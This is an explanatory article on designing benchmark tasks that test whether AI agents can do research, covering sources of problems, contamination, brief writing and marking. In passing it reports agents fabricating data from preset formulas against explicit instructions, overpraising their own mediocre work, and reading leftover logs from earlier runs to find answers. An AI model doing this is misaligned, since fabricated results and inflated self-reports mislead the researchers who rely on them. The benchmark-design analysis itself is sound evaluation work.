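# Designing benchmark tasks that test whether language models can do research

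## What a research task asks that an examination question does not

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to test and compare AI systems. Benchmarks for the scientific ability of large language models have mostly resembled examinations, with closed questions that each have one short correct answer and give the model no choice of what to investigate. More recently, researchers have begun to build benchmarks from research tasks, which give the model a motivation and an objective but let it choose the method. For example, the model might have to estimate a quantity from messy data or find a faster algorithm.

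### Models, agents and harnesses

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text, which is enough for an examination question. Research usually also means running code, opening files and responding to the results, so designers of research tasks tend to test agents. An agent is a language model that acts in steps, using tools such as a code interpreter, and chooses each step based on the result of the previous one. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as an autonomous research agent only if the system, rather than a person, selects the next action within at least one stage of the research.

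The software around the model, called the harness, gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. A model can take in only so much text at a time, so on a long job the harness also controls what carries over from earlier work. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that condensing the earlier work was not enough for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on long jobs. Its engineers had to clear the earlier text and restart the model with a handover file describing the state of the work. A score on a research task therefore measures the model and harness together, and the same model might score differently with another harness. Scores also vary by chance because a model's output changes from run to run, so Anthropic's evaluators run several attempts at each task, which they call trials.

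### How closed questions work

GPQA, a "graduate-level Google-proof Q&A" benchmark, has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Marking is easy because a program only has to compare the model's choice with the correct option. The questions were designed to be hard to look up. Abram (2026), in *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems*, reports that people with doctorates in other fields scored about 34% with free use of the web, while specialists scored 65% to 74%. Diamond, a popular subset, contains only the questions that the specialists got right and the outsiders got wrong. Leading models now score above 90% on Diamond in some evaluations, so it is close to saturation, the point at which the best models score too high for a benchmark to separate them.

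About three quarters of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) have no answer options and require a short exact answer. One asks how many paired tendons a certain small bone in a hummingbird supports. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe how they built the exam in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees, wrote questions, each with an answer and a detailed solution. A question went on to review only if several leading models failed it. Out of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions got through. Reviewers with graduate degrees then worked on the wording with the contributors, and the organizers and expert reviewers approved the final set.

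A short answer can be written in several forms, such as a fraction or a decimal, so HLE uses a language model as a judge to mark each answer against a reference answer. The reference answer is the one the question's writers consider correct. The judge has little to decide, because contributors had to write precise, unambiguous questions and could not submit open-ended ones. These rules restrict HLE to structured academic problems, so the Center for AI Safety and its partners write that a high score "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities".

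### Three properties of a research task

*PRL-BENCH* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark made from recent physics papers, names three properties that a task should share with real research.

A task is exploration-oriented if it gives the model an objective but not a method for reaching it. It is long-horizon if it needs many steps, some of which depend on earlier ones. It has a verifiable outcome if the result can be marked by a program or against a fixed list of criteria, without fresh expert judgment. Such a list is called a rubric, and it often assigns points to each item.

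A task can easily have some of these properties without the others. A recipe with forty steps is long-horizon, but the cook has nothing to discover. No program can mark an essay on the future of physics, because the request leaves nearly everything open. A research task has to be long-horizon, open-ended and markable by a program, and much of the designer's work goes into the brief, the text and files that the model receives at the start.

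### One outbreak, two tasks

An invented example shows what changes. A new infection reaches an island of 5,000 people. As a closed question, the matter might read: if each case would infect two others on average in a population with no immunity, and people mix at random, what share of the islanders will have caught the infection by the end? A standard formula settles it. Write *R* for the number of people one case would infect and *z* for the final share. Then

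*z* = 1 − e^(−*Rz*),

and for *R* = 2 the answer is about 0.80. The solver has to know the formula and get the arithmetic right.

In the research task, the island's clinic wants to know how many infections it missed. The brief contains the clinic's diary, its daily counts of recorded cases (1,195 in total), and a list of pairs in which one patient is known to have infected the other, with the dates on which each fell ill. The objective is to estimate, to within three percentage points, what share of all infections the clinic recorded. Neither *R* nor the formula appears anywhere in the task.

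One way is to estimate *R* from the early growth in cases and the typical gap between one illness and the next. The formula then gives the total number of infections, and dividing 1,195 by that total gives the share the clinic caught. If *R* is 2, the total is about 3,980 and the share is 30%.

But the diary mentions in passing that the clinic began testing far more people in the second week, so recorded cases rose faster than infections from then on. A solver who overlooks this might estimate *R* at 3, which implies about 4,700 infections and an answer of 25%, outside the tolerance. However, a simulated outbreak with *R* at 3 peaks earlier than the one in the clinic's records. A solver who compares the two curves has a reason to distrust the estimate, go back to the diary and use only the days before the testing changed.

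The authors can mark the answer because they generated the records with a simulation and know the true share. Fresh simulated data also protect against contamination, the presence of a task or its answer in a model's training data. To see where a model went wrong, the authors can ask for *R* as a checkpoint, a smaller question from the larger task that is marked separately. They can also run a hint test, in which they give the task again with one added sentence, such as a warning about the change in testing, and see how much the scores rise.

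### Why leave the method open?

A researcher has to choose a method, put the steps in a workable order and notice when something has failed. If an examination question supplies the method and the order, it can't distinguish a model that would have chosen them well from one that would have chosen them badly.

Zhang and colleagues' main criticism of earlier benchmarks, including HLE, is that their problems have clear solution paths and so give little insight into whether a model can plan and adapt. Abram makes a similar point based on scientific practice, which he says consists largely of forming hypotheses, questioning assumptions, catching mistakes and sensing which approaches are promising. A single-shot question instead rewards recall and routine computation. It also encourages guessing, because the marker can't tell a lucky guess from a sound derivation.

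Closed questions can require planning, so the complaint goes too far if it means that they never do. A hard mathematics problem in HLE doesn't state which method to use, and a solver may try several that fail before finding one that works. But the closed format settles in advance what to find out, and that the question contains what the solver needs. In the outbreak example, the difficulty lies in deciding which records matter and which of them to distrust. The difference is one of degree, but it is large. A low score on a research task doesn't prove bad planning, because the model may not know the field.

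Some direct evidence suggests that agents can carry out the steps of research and still make poor research choices. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave an agent six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without help and proposed directions close to those in the human-written papers. But they dismissed those directions based on small or synthetic datasets, dropped their most ambitious targets within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. When automated reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents added caveats. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed both results and rejected them.

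Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The harness might also have caused the failures, so the team repeated one experiment with another model in its own harness and saw nearly all of them again. Closed questions could not have exposed most of these failures, because the agents would have had no research direction to abandon.

### The more open the task, the harder the marking

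The answer to the clinic's question is a number. A brief that asked how the island should prepare for the next outbreak would be closer to what a health office wants to know, and it would give the model far more freedom in how to answer. But it would have no reference answer, and two epidemiologists might disagree about which of two good replies is better.

Kirgis and colleagues note that automatic marking is objective, repeatable and cheap, but it restricts a benchmark to tasks whose success can be judged by measures fixed in advance. Their own method avoids this restriction but takes days of work by people who know the exact question, which is why they covered only two papers. Ordinary peer review is not an easy alternative. When the AI conference NeurIPS sent the same submissions to two separate committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

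Designers also can't rely on the agent to report whether it succeeded. Anthropic found that agents tend to praise their own work confidently even when a human can see that it is mediocre. Ding and colleagues conclude from their survey that results are easiest to trust where an independent checker decides which ones count. Their examples include FunSearch, a system in which a language model proposes programs and an evaluator runs each one, and formal proofs, which software can check line by line.

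Strict checking can penalize the inventiveness that an open task is meant to allow. Anthropic mentions a case in which a model failed an evaluation as written even though it had produced a better solution for the user. Abram points to the same risk in tasks that ask a model to reproduce a published result. If the paper contains an error and the model corrects it, the marking scheme counts the correction as a failure.

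### What is at stake

AI companies already give research tasks to agents and publish estimates of how often the agents succeed. OpenAI published such estimates on November 18 in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Among delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, its agents completed an estimated 46% without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. Between August and mid-October, the estimated success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models.

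Stronger models and better choices about what to hand over could both explain the doubling since March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they delegate. A benchmark can separate these explanations because every new model faces the same tasks.

Marking is a problem in this work too. In an earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI explained that it used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents had succeeded and left out cases with an uncertain outcome. It has since updated its method, but any success rate that excludes such cases will tend to miss the most open-ended work, where success is hardest to define.

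People at OpenAI also still decide which questions to pursue. The company said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to The Rundown AI, the researchers OpenAI interviewed for the November report still found fault with the agents' research judgment. A success rate on tasks that a person has defined is little evidence of how quickly that judgment is improving.

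## Choosing the problem and keeping its answer out of reach

Benchmark designers need problems whose answers they know and the model doesn't. These requirements conflict because designers can be surest of an answer that other scientists have checked and published, but a published answer may already be in the model's training data. How badly they conflict depends on where the designers get their problems.

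### Six sources of problems

Recently published papers offer peer-reviewed results in almost any field, and PRL-BENCH draws on them. But a paper includes the method as well as the answer, so if it leaks to the model, both are exposed.

**Unpublished results** are safer. More than 50 physicists wrote new problems from their own research for CritPt (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025, *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*). Writing such problems takes a lot of expert time, and no journal has reviewed the answers.

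Terminal-Bench-Science uses **workflows that a scientist has already run**, which resemble daily work and are certain to be feasible. However, the scientist probably took one of several possible routes, and a marking scheme built around that route may fail a model that takes another.

LabBench uses **archived laboratory decisions**, which preserve the uncertainty that published papers tend to leave out. An archive records what a laboratory knew, what it did next and what happened, but not what would have happened if the laboratory had chosen differently. This makes it hard to score a model that disagrees with the original decision.

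**Directions nobody has pursued**, as in *Into the Unknown*, have no answer to leak. They also have no answer to mark against.

In **simulated worlds**, the task designers invent the laws and the model has to discover them by experiment. The designers know the correct answer exactly and no textbook contains it, but the simulated world is simpler than the real one.

Paper reproduction and simulated-world tasks measure quite different abilities, because a model reproducing a paper works on real science with a method it is given, whereas a model in a simulated world has to choose its own method for studying invented science.

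### Reproducing a published paper

*PRBench* (Qiu, Deng et al., 2026) contains 30 tasks built from papers in 11 subfields of physics. Research groups at Peking University nominated papers whose main results came from substantial computation, such as a simulation. A paper qualified only if it described its method in enough detail to stand alone and the computation could finish within a few hours. An expert then reproduced the results from start to finish and saved the numbers, and another expert checked the work.

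The agent receives the full paper and a list of the outputs it must produce. It writes the code, runs it and saves the data, which a second agent marks against the expert's version. The overall score is a weighted sum:

score = 0.05 × method + 0.30 × code + 0.60 × data + 0.05 × completeness

The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 34% overall. It scored 78% for understanding the method and 92% for completeness, but 43% for code and 21% for data. Qiu and colleagues counted a paper as reproduced only if the agent scored above 90% on all four parts, which no agent did on any task.

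The agents could usually describe a method but then failed to carry it out. In a nuclear physics task, one agent replaced the paper's full equations with a simpler one. Total binding energies and nuclear sizes were roughly right, but the energies of individual particles were off by 6 to 14 MeV (million electronvolts), when the tolerance was 0.5 MeV. Some agents made up their data. In a task that involved simulating a many-particle quantum system, the agent's scripts plotted curves from formulas with preset constants instead of the simulation's results, which the instructions had explicitly forbidden.

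These scores measure how faithfully the agent follows a paper more than how well it explores, because the agent never has to decide what to calculate or which approach to try. It still needs some judgment, because papers often omit details such as starting values or the test for whether a calculation has converged. Qiu and colleagues found that agents filled these gaps with common defaults instead of working out what suited the paper.

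Newer agents still struggle with reproduction. *PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) sets 93 tasks in 12 research areas, from antennas to robotics, each using the field's specialist software. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra earned 59% of the marks on average but scored above 90% on only 13 tasks. On 71 tasks, none of the ten agents tested succeeded. GPT-6 Astra scored 73% for building the scientific model and 53% for showing that the results supported the paper's claim. The tasks and marking differ from PRBench's, so the rise from 34% there to 59% here doesn't measure progress.

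In PaperBenchX, the agent can see the paper's reported values, so the grading must give no credit for copying them. The evaluators delete the agent's outputs, rerun its code from scratch without a network connection, and grade only what the rerun produces. Logs and raw data must support each conclusion, which makes it hard to earn marks with a program that only prints the published number. Each task took about ten hours of doctoral-level work to build and check.

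### Discovering the laws of an invented world

*An AI Scientist Benchmark* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026), from the British government research funding agency ARIA, tests whether AI can discover rules it has never seen. It describes five virtual worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal inference. Each has about five hidden rules, and experiments turn out differently than they would on Earth.

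The agent, Albert, gets three to six simulated instruments and up to 24 hours. Albert first explores, and then one part of the harness proposes several hypotheses with experiments to test them. Another part picks one, a third runs the experiment, and the cycle repeats until Albert submits a theory. Models from two companies then count how many of the rules it found, and people have checked many of the results.

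GPT-5.5 found all five chemistry rules, while Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the causal world, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five in ecology, physics or genetics. Rowstron and Chadha take this unevenness as a sign that the worlds require different mixtures of skills. Chance could explain some of it, because each figure is the best of only three runs. The scoring also favors guessing, because an agent loses no points for adding false rules to the true ones.

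The rules are secret to keep them out of future training data, so outsiders can't judge whether the worlds are fair. Rowstron and Chadha themselves ask whether worlds that models helped generate might favor models.

NewtonBench starts from known physics instead. Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *NewtonBench*, made 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics by altering established laws. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, give gravity as an example. Newton's law for the force *F* between masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ at distance *r* is

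*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

and the altered version is

*F* = *G*′ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*^1.5.

The agent chooses the masses and the distance, and the simulator returns the force. Under Newton's law, doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. In the altered world, it cuts the force to about 0.35 of its former value. Since 1/2^1.5 ≈ 0.35, the agent can work out that the exponent on distance is 1.5. An agent that recites the textbook law would wrongly answer 2. The new constant *G*′ has different units from *G*, so the formula still yields a force. According to *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), all of NewtonBench's alterations keep units consistent.

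Designers of such a world can also adjust its difficulty by complicating the law or placing it inside a larger system. Zheng and colleagues found that success fell steeply as the systems became more complex or the measurements became noisy. Giving the more capable models a code interpreter could make them worse, because they stopped exploring too early and settled for a mediocre formula.

Settling early is a failure of exploration, and an analysis of failed runs also suggests poor exploration. In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) sorted the failures of one small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on NewtonBench. The most common failure was making claims that the agent's own data didn't support. In about a quarter of failures, the agent recognized that the evidence conflicted with its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis anyway.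 PRBench can't test for much of this because its agents don't have to come up with the hypothesis.

### What an invented world leaves out

As in the outbreak example, marking is simple because the authors set the truth themselves, but this control also removes some of the hardest parts of science. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out that NewtonBench tells the agent which variables matter, although researchers often have to find that out. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) makes the same criticism of earlier interactive benchmarks. Its agents release test particles in worlds with unusual forces and infer the law from the particles' noisy paths, but they still know that they should look for a law.

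In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed 12 models in simulated rooms and gave them no question to answer. Fourteen of the rooms had one altered physical law each. GPT-6 Astra identified the law and supported it with adequate experiments in 16.7% of runs, while the other 11 models never did. Its rate rose to 28.6% when the team asked it to find a law, told it that the physics might be altered and gave it a clue about the room. The clue may account for much of the increase, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of being given a question.

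A problem set in an invented world may also be too hard for anyone to solve, since no scientist has solved it before. Expert scientists tried the challenge tasks in *DiscoveryWorld* (2024), an early set of 120 simulated discovery tasks, and found them difficult but solvable.

It is less clear whether success in an invented world carries over to real science. Huang and colleagues' SciLaws-Bench presents 118 problems in two forms. In one, the model looks for a formula that fits real data better than the published formulas do. In the other, it queries a simulator that runs on an altered version of a published formula. Across 14 models, average scores on the two forms had a correlation of 0.83. But across problems, GPT-6's scores on the two forms had a correlation of only 0.06.

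Some of that gap comes from the marking, which is based on accurate prediction for the real data but on the right structure for the simulator. Still, the results better support using invented worlds to rank models than using them to predict which real problems a model will solve.

### Contamination and retrieval

A model may have seen the answer in training, which is called contamination, or it may find the answer during the test, usually on the web, which is a retrieval leak. Blocking web access doesn't remove what the model learned in training, and a model trained before the paper containing the answer was published can still find that paper if it has web access.

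Closed questions often appear online with their answers. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports web searches for 513 questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark covering 57 subjects. For 13.8% of the questions, the search results contained both the correct answer and much of the question's wording.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, tracked search agents on six medical benchmarks. On the worst-affected benchmark, an agent's searches turned up answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. When an agent retrieved a leaked answer, it was right more than 95% of the time. Even so, the researchers estimate that leaks inflated overall scores by at most 4%.

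A leak does more damage to a research task because an agent that finds the source paper gets the method as well as the answer. A task meant to test exploration then becomes a test of reproduction. A wrong final answer doesn't show that the agent worked without the paper, because agents often fail at reproduction too.

Disabling search keeps a model from looking up the answer, but it also takes away an ordinary research tool. On 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Wang and colleagues' main agent scored 25% with search and 15% without it. They estimate that leaks explain less than half of that difference, so much of the benefit was probably legitimate. They recommend blocking access to benchmark materials and recording every search and page visit so that auditors can check for leaks afterward.

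Agents can also find answers on the test computer. In ARIA's early runs, some agents looked through logs left visible from previous attempts. Rowstron and Chadha consider this behavior reasonable for an agent and see the access as a flaw in the setup, and they now isolate each run.

### Keeping answers private or changing them

Benchmark designers can publish the questions and keep the answers private, as Zhu and colleagues did for 70 of CritPt's 71 main problems. They can also hold back whole tasks, as Wu and colleagues did when they released 12 of PaperBenchX's 93 tasks and kept the rest as a hidden test set. Holding back tasks protects more but leaves outsiders less to inspect. Neither measure helps if a published paper already contains the result.

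When a task is based on a published result, its designers can change the problem so that the published answer is wrong. SciLaws-Bench tests how well this works. Huang and colleagues first asked 14 models to write down each published formula given only a description of its variables. Of the 118 formulas, 11 could be recalled by all the models and 46 by none.

On the altered versions, models recovered the published part of the law in 92% of attempts when every model knew the original formula, and in 61% when none did. They recovered the complete altered law in only 12% to 13% of attempts, however familiar the original was. Knowing the original helped models recover the published part but gave no visible advantage on the new part.

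Altering a problem therefore works, as long as the marking focuses on what changed. SciLaws-Bench gives half marks for the published form, and a model can earn some of those marks from memory.

### How long a late date protects a task

A simpler defense is to use problems that appeared after a model's training data ends. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) cites an informal test from March 2023 in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 on the programming contest site Codeforces, and none of ten recent ones. Twenty problems is a small sample, but the contrast is hard to explain without contamination.

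The date on a journal article can mislead, because physicists usually post a preprint months before the journal publishes. Computer science papers can have a similar gap. The NewtonBench paper first went online on October 8, 2025, was last revised on February 24, 2026, and belongs to the 2026 program of ICLR, a machine learning conference. A model with training data up to December 2025 could have learned from the preprint, but anyone going by the conference date would count the paper as new. The safe date is the day any version first became public, including a thesis or a code release.

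The protection also expires, because newer models have later training data. *AntiLeakBench* (2024) used questions about facts that changed in 2022 for models whose data mostly ended around September of that year. Newer models, with data up to about the end of 2023, needed questions from a later period. Old and new models then answer different questions, which makes it harder to tell whether the new ones have improved. Keeping the same questions would allow a direct comparison, but the newer models may have seen the answers in training.

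A model with search can find a paper posted yesterday, so benchmark designers who rely on late publication dates also have to restrict search. If the tasks take place in a simulated world, designers can change its laws and generate new tasks whenever they suspect a leak.

### Matching the source to the purpose

| What the authors want to test | Source of problems | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
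| Carrying out a known method accurately | Published papers, with the method supplied | Rerun the code and mark only what it produces |
| Finding a method for a real problem | Unpublished results, or published ones with substantial changes | Keep answers private and have a second expert check them |
| Doing a field's everyday computing work | Workflows a scientist has already run | Accept valid routes other than the scientist's |
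| Deciding what to do next with incomplete evidence | Archived laboratory decisions | Don't assume that the laboratory chose best |
| Proposing and developing new research | Directions nobody has pursued | Budget for expert judgment, since no reference answer exists |
| Designing experiments and revising hypotheses | Simulated worlds with altered laws | Isolate each run and confirm that people can solve the tasks |

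## Writing the brief: motivation, objective and no stated method

Once designers have chosen a problem with a known answer, they have to write a brief that gives the model the motivation, the objective, and any data and definitions it needs, without revealing the method. PRL-Bench, the physics benchmark introduced earlier, follows this pattern, and its published sample task shows that this is hard to do well.

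### How PRL-Bench sets its tasks

PRL-Bench has 100 tasks, each adapted from a paper published since August 2025 in *Physical Review Letters*, a leading physics journal. The papers cover astrophysics, condensed matter physics, high-energy physics, quantum information and statistical physics. All are theoretical or computational, so a model can do the work without a laboratory. *Advancing and Evaluating AI Agents for Frontier Physics Research* (Miao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the designers left out papers that required inaccessible data or too much computing, and changed the problems so that the published results wouldn't serve as answers. Experts estimated that each task would take a specialized doctoral student more than six hours.

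Each task has a motivation, a list of "core tasks", reference answers with a rubric, and a worked solution. In the first evaluation, models could run code but couldn't search the web, and each model attempted every task five times. GPT-5 judged the attempts, added up the points and converted the total to a scale of 0 to 100. The best model in April 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 44.27.

The judge also assigned each failed subtask one of four error types: a wrong concept or formula, an invalid step in a derivation, a calculation mistake, or an incomplete answer. Wrong concepts and formulas were common. The designers attribute the failures to missing knowledge, unstable derivations and numerical mistakes, and especially to the models' difficulty with long tasks. The judge had to choose one type per subtask, so the labels can't show how one error led to another.

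Miao and colleagues' paper first appeared in December 2025, and a revised version includes newer results. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 44.76 in a simple harness that alternates between reasoning and using tools, 48.62 in OpenAI's Codex, and 51.08 in PhysMaster, the team's own harness, which explores several solution paths. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 23.27 in the simple harness, about half its April score, but the revised scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones because the new evaluation used a different judge, three runs instead of five, and a sixth field of physics.

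*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) gave more recent models a similar but stricter test. It covered 22 models and used 56 tasks that physicists had created from their own research. To pass, an agent had to get every numerical check right and write a paper that met all the essential requirements. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 27.4% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra passed 23.2%. PRL-Bench gives partial credit, so the lower figures here don't mean that newer models are worse at physics.

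### What to state and what to withhold

The brief should leave out the method but still lead to a unique answer. Two competent solvers who use different valid methods should get the same result, within a stated tolerance.

To apply this rule, an author can ask where a solver would get each missing piece of information. A solver can find a suitable algorithm by reading, thinking and experimenting, which is part of the research. But research won't reveal which of two common definitions the author had in mind, so the author has to state the definition.

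In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a similar test when they audited six physics benchmarks. They faulted a question for omitting an assumption if a solver needed that assumption to determine the intended answer and couldn't infer it unambiguously from the text.

PhysClosureBench, a set of 50 physics tasks, divides the decisions in much the same way. In *From Research Goals to Scientific Closure*, Mao, Dai and colleagues (2026) specify the question, the physical setting, the parameters, the constraints and the computing limits, and leave the agent to choose the numerical method, the quantities to calculate and the checks to run. They reproduced every source result by hand before including it, partly to confirm that a solver could recover it under the stated conditions.

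The models did best at setting up the problem, which these briefs largely specify. Claude Opus 5 met 86% of the criteria for correct setup, but only 60% of those for producing the required outputs and 53% of those for explaining the mechanism. A mistake in the setup can also ruin the later steps, so these scores don't prove that choosing the method is the hard part.

The marking has to leave the choice of method as open as the brief does. In *RSI-Atlas* (2026), agents receive earlier work with a known limitation and have to improve on it. The benchmark treats every method that meets the constraints as equally valid, and resemblance to the paper the task is based on does not affect the score.

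Sometimes the task's author does care about the method. One FrontierPhysics task asked for a general way of simplifying a class of physics models. GPT-6 Astra passed the numerical tests, but mostly by using a special symmetry that wouldn't help with other models in the class, and two of its three runs failed. The objection to this solution was fair, because the author had asked for a general approach. An even clearer brief could have required the submitted method to work on a second model, so that the marker could test whether it was general.

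### When several answers are right

Challenge 44 in CritPt, a set of physics problems that researchers wrote from their own work, asks for the lowest energy of a small magnetic system with spins on a honeycomb grid. The original question was ambiguous because it set the interaction strength to 1 but didn't include the formula for the energy.

Physicists have two common ways to write a spin. Pauli matrices, written σ, take the values +1 and −1, while spin operators, written *S*, take half those values. Each term in the energy multiplies two neighboring spins, and

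*S*₁*S*₂ = (σ₁/2)(σ₂/2) = σ₁σ₂/4.

The two conventions therefore give energies that differ by a factor of four, and both fit the question. Ansari and colleagues' expert fixed the ambiguity by adding the energy formula in terms of Pauli matrices. The formula makes the answer unique but does not show how to find it.

The auditors found faults in 21 of the 56 CritPt challenges they examined, repaired 19 of them and excluded the other two. In their own grading, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% before the repairs and 87.5% on the 54 remaining challenges afterward. The modest rise suggests that a model can often guess what an ambiguous question means, although a benchmark shouldn't reward this.

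Ambiguity is also common outside physics. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) examines 17 questions that experts had revised in BIXBench, a benchmark for biological data analysis. Of the 24 separate faults in these questions, 21 were in the instructions. One question, for example, did not make clear what counted as a "site". Some reference answers were also wrong because the programs that produced them had implemented one reading of a vague instruction.

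*TestJack* (2026) classifies 29 of the 113 prompts in the coding benchmark DeepSWE as underspecified. One prompt asked for a program that reports a counter of consecutive recoveries. The reference solution reset the counter to zero before reporting it, but the prompt also allowed another coherent reading. All the solutions the auditors checked passed the official tests, but every one of them would have failed a stricter test based on the reference solution.

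FrontierPhysics shows how much such faults can affect a score. Physicists reviewed all 168 of GPT-6 Astra's runs in one round and found nine that had failed despite correct work. One was a marking mistake, and the other eight came from problems with task design, such as unclear briefs and overly strict tolerances. In a task about neutron stars, one run failed because the convention for the starting assumptions was ambiguous. Few runs had passed, so correcting the nine results raised the pass rate by more than a third, from 14.9% to 20.2%.

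### When the brief gives the route away

Paper reproduction tasks, such as those in Qiu and colleagues' PRBench, are the extreme case because they give the agent the full method. They are suitable for testing execution but not exploration.

A brief can also reveal the method less obviously, by naming a technique, listing the intermediate quantities in a convenient order or including a parameter that only one technique uses. In the outbreak example, one sentence telling the solver to ignore cases after the first week would remove the hardest decision.

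FrontierPhysics reviewers check that a brief doesn't contain knowledge that a competent researcher should have or be able to work out. Even so, it can be hard to judge how much to include, as one of the benchmark's example tasks shows.

In that task, the agent has to find the laser setting at which a chain of atoms changes from a disordered pattern to an ordered one. The brief describes the apparatus, defines the measure of order, and lists questions for the agent to answer: which theory describes the change, how the measure of order depends on chain length, and what algorithm and chain lengths would give a precise enough answer. These questions leave a lot of physics to discover, but they also reveal that the agent should simulate chains of different lengths and compare them.

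Elsewhere, the same brief gives too little information. It mentions that the experiment operates in a regime where an excited atom prevents its neighbors from becoming excited. The author meant this to imply that the agent should simplify its equations or discard some measurements. GPT-6 Astra missed the implication in all three runs. The reviewers recorded this as a failure to follow instructions, but also noted that the assumption was unclear.

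According to You and colleagues, 26% of GPT-6 Astra's failed runs involved trouble with the instructions, and the authors often believed that a human expert would have understood them. If so, misunderstanding them is a real weakness in the model. But an author is a poor judge of whether another expert would understand the instructions, because the author already knows what they were supposed to mean.

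### A sample task in lattice gauge theory

PRL-Bench's sample task comes from *Accurate Gauge-Invariant Tensor Network Simulations* (Wu and Liu, 2025). Lattice gauge theories describe particles and forces on a grid instead of in continuous space. Particles sit on the grid points, and the force field has a value on each link between neighboring points. The simplest case in the task has no particles, and the field *E* on each link can be 0, 1 or 2.

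The energy has two competing parts. The electric part is

*H*ₑ = *g* Σ (2 − 2 cos(2π*E*/3)),

where the sum runs over all links. A link with no field contributes nothing, while a link with *E* = 1 or 2 contributes 3*g*. The magnetic part, with strength *h*, favors fluctuations in the field around each small square of the grid. When *g* is small, the fluctuations dominate. When *g* is large, most links have no field. On large grids with *h* = 1, the system switches abruptly between these behaviors at about *g* = 0.375.

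Physicists want to know the ground state, which is the state with the lowest energy. It combines all the permitted field patterns, each with its own weight, and the number of patterns grows exponentially with the size of the grid. Wu and Liu studied grids of up to 32 × 32 points using a tensor network, which replaces the list of weights with a grid of small tables. The bond dimension, *D*, sets the size of the tables.

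The sample task has four parts:

| Subtask | What the model has to find | Points in the heading | Points in the marking scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first and second derivatives of the ground-state energy with respect to *g*, on a 5 × 5 grid | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | Two measures of a striped pattern, *D*ₓ and *D*ᵧ, on a 6 × 6 grid with a fixed charge at every point | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | The energy of the "central 3 × 3" part of a 4 × 4 grid, with particles on half the points | 1 | 1 |
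| 4 | The energy and the state of one square at each of three times after a disturbance, on a 6 × 6 grid | 5 | 8 |

The sample reveals part of the method, so the solver doesn't have to choose an approach. Its introduction recommends tensor networks and specifies the type to use, and the first subtask sets *D*, a parameter that has no meaning in most other methods, to 6.

The solver doesn't need a tensor network on grids this small either. With no particles or charges, the 5 × 5 grid has one free choice of three values for each of its 16 small squares, so there are 3¹⁶, or about 43 million, permitted field patterns. A computer can find the ground state of a system that size directly. This exact ground state may differ slightly from the best state that a network with *D* = 6 can represent, and the brief also doesn't make clear which one the solver should use.

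The sample also omits information that no solver could infer. It divides the energy into three named parts without giving their formulas, and it doesn't define *D*ₓ or *D*ᵧ. Wu and Liu's paper does both, but the model has no access to it. In the second subtask, where the field has only two values, their formula for *D*ₓ counts a link with a field as 4. A solver who counted it as 1 would report a squared value of 0.015 instead of the reference answer, 0.242.

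The third subtask refers to the central 3 × 3 part of a 4 × 4 grid, but a 3 × 3 block can't be centered in a grid that size. The fourth subtask tells the solver to create a local disturbance without specifying which of the grid's 25 squares to disturb. A disturbance in a corner would spread differently from one in the middle, so the requested values depend on a choice the solver has to guess.

The reference answers have far more digits than a marker could justify requiring. One is −179.0345184105, and another has 16 decimal places, but the sample gives no tolerance. Wu and Liu report a statistical uncertainty of about 10⁻⁵, so a solver who followed their approach couldn't reproduce all those digits. The judge's instructions require answers to match "sufficiently" but don't define the word, so the judge has to decide how close an answer must be.

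Finally, the fourth subtask is headed as worth five points, but its marking scheme lists eight. Three of these are for the total energy at three different times. Because energy is conserved, the reference answer is −34.64316 each time, and the solver gets another point for recognizing that it doesn't change. A solver could therefore earn half of the eight points by calculating the energy just after the disturbance, without simulating what happens next.

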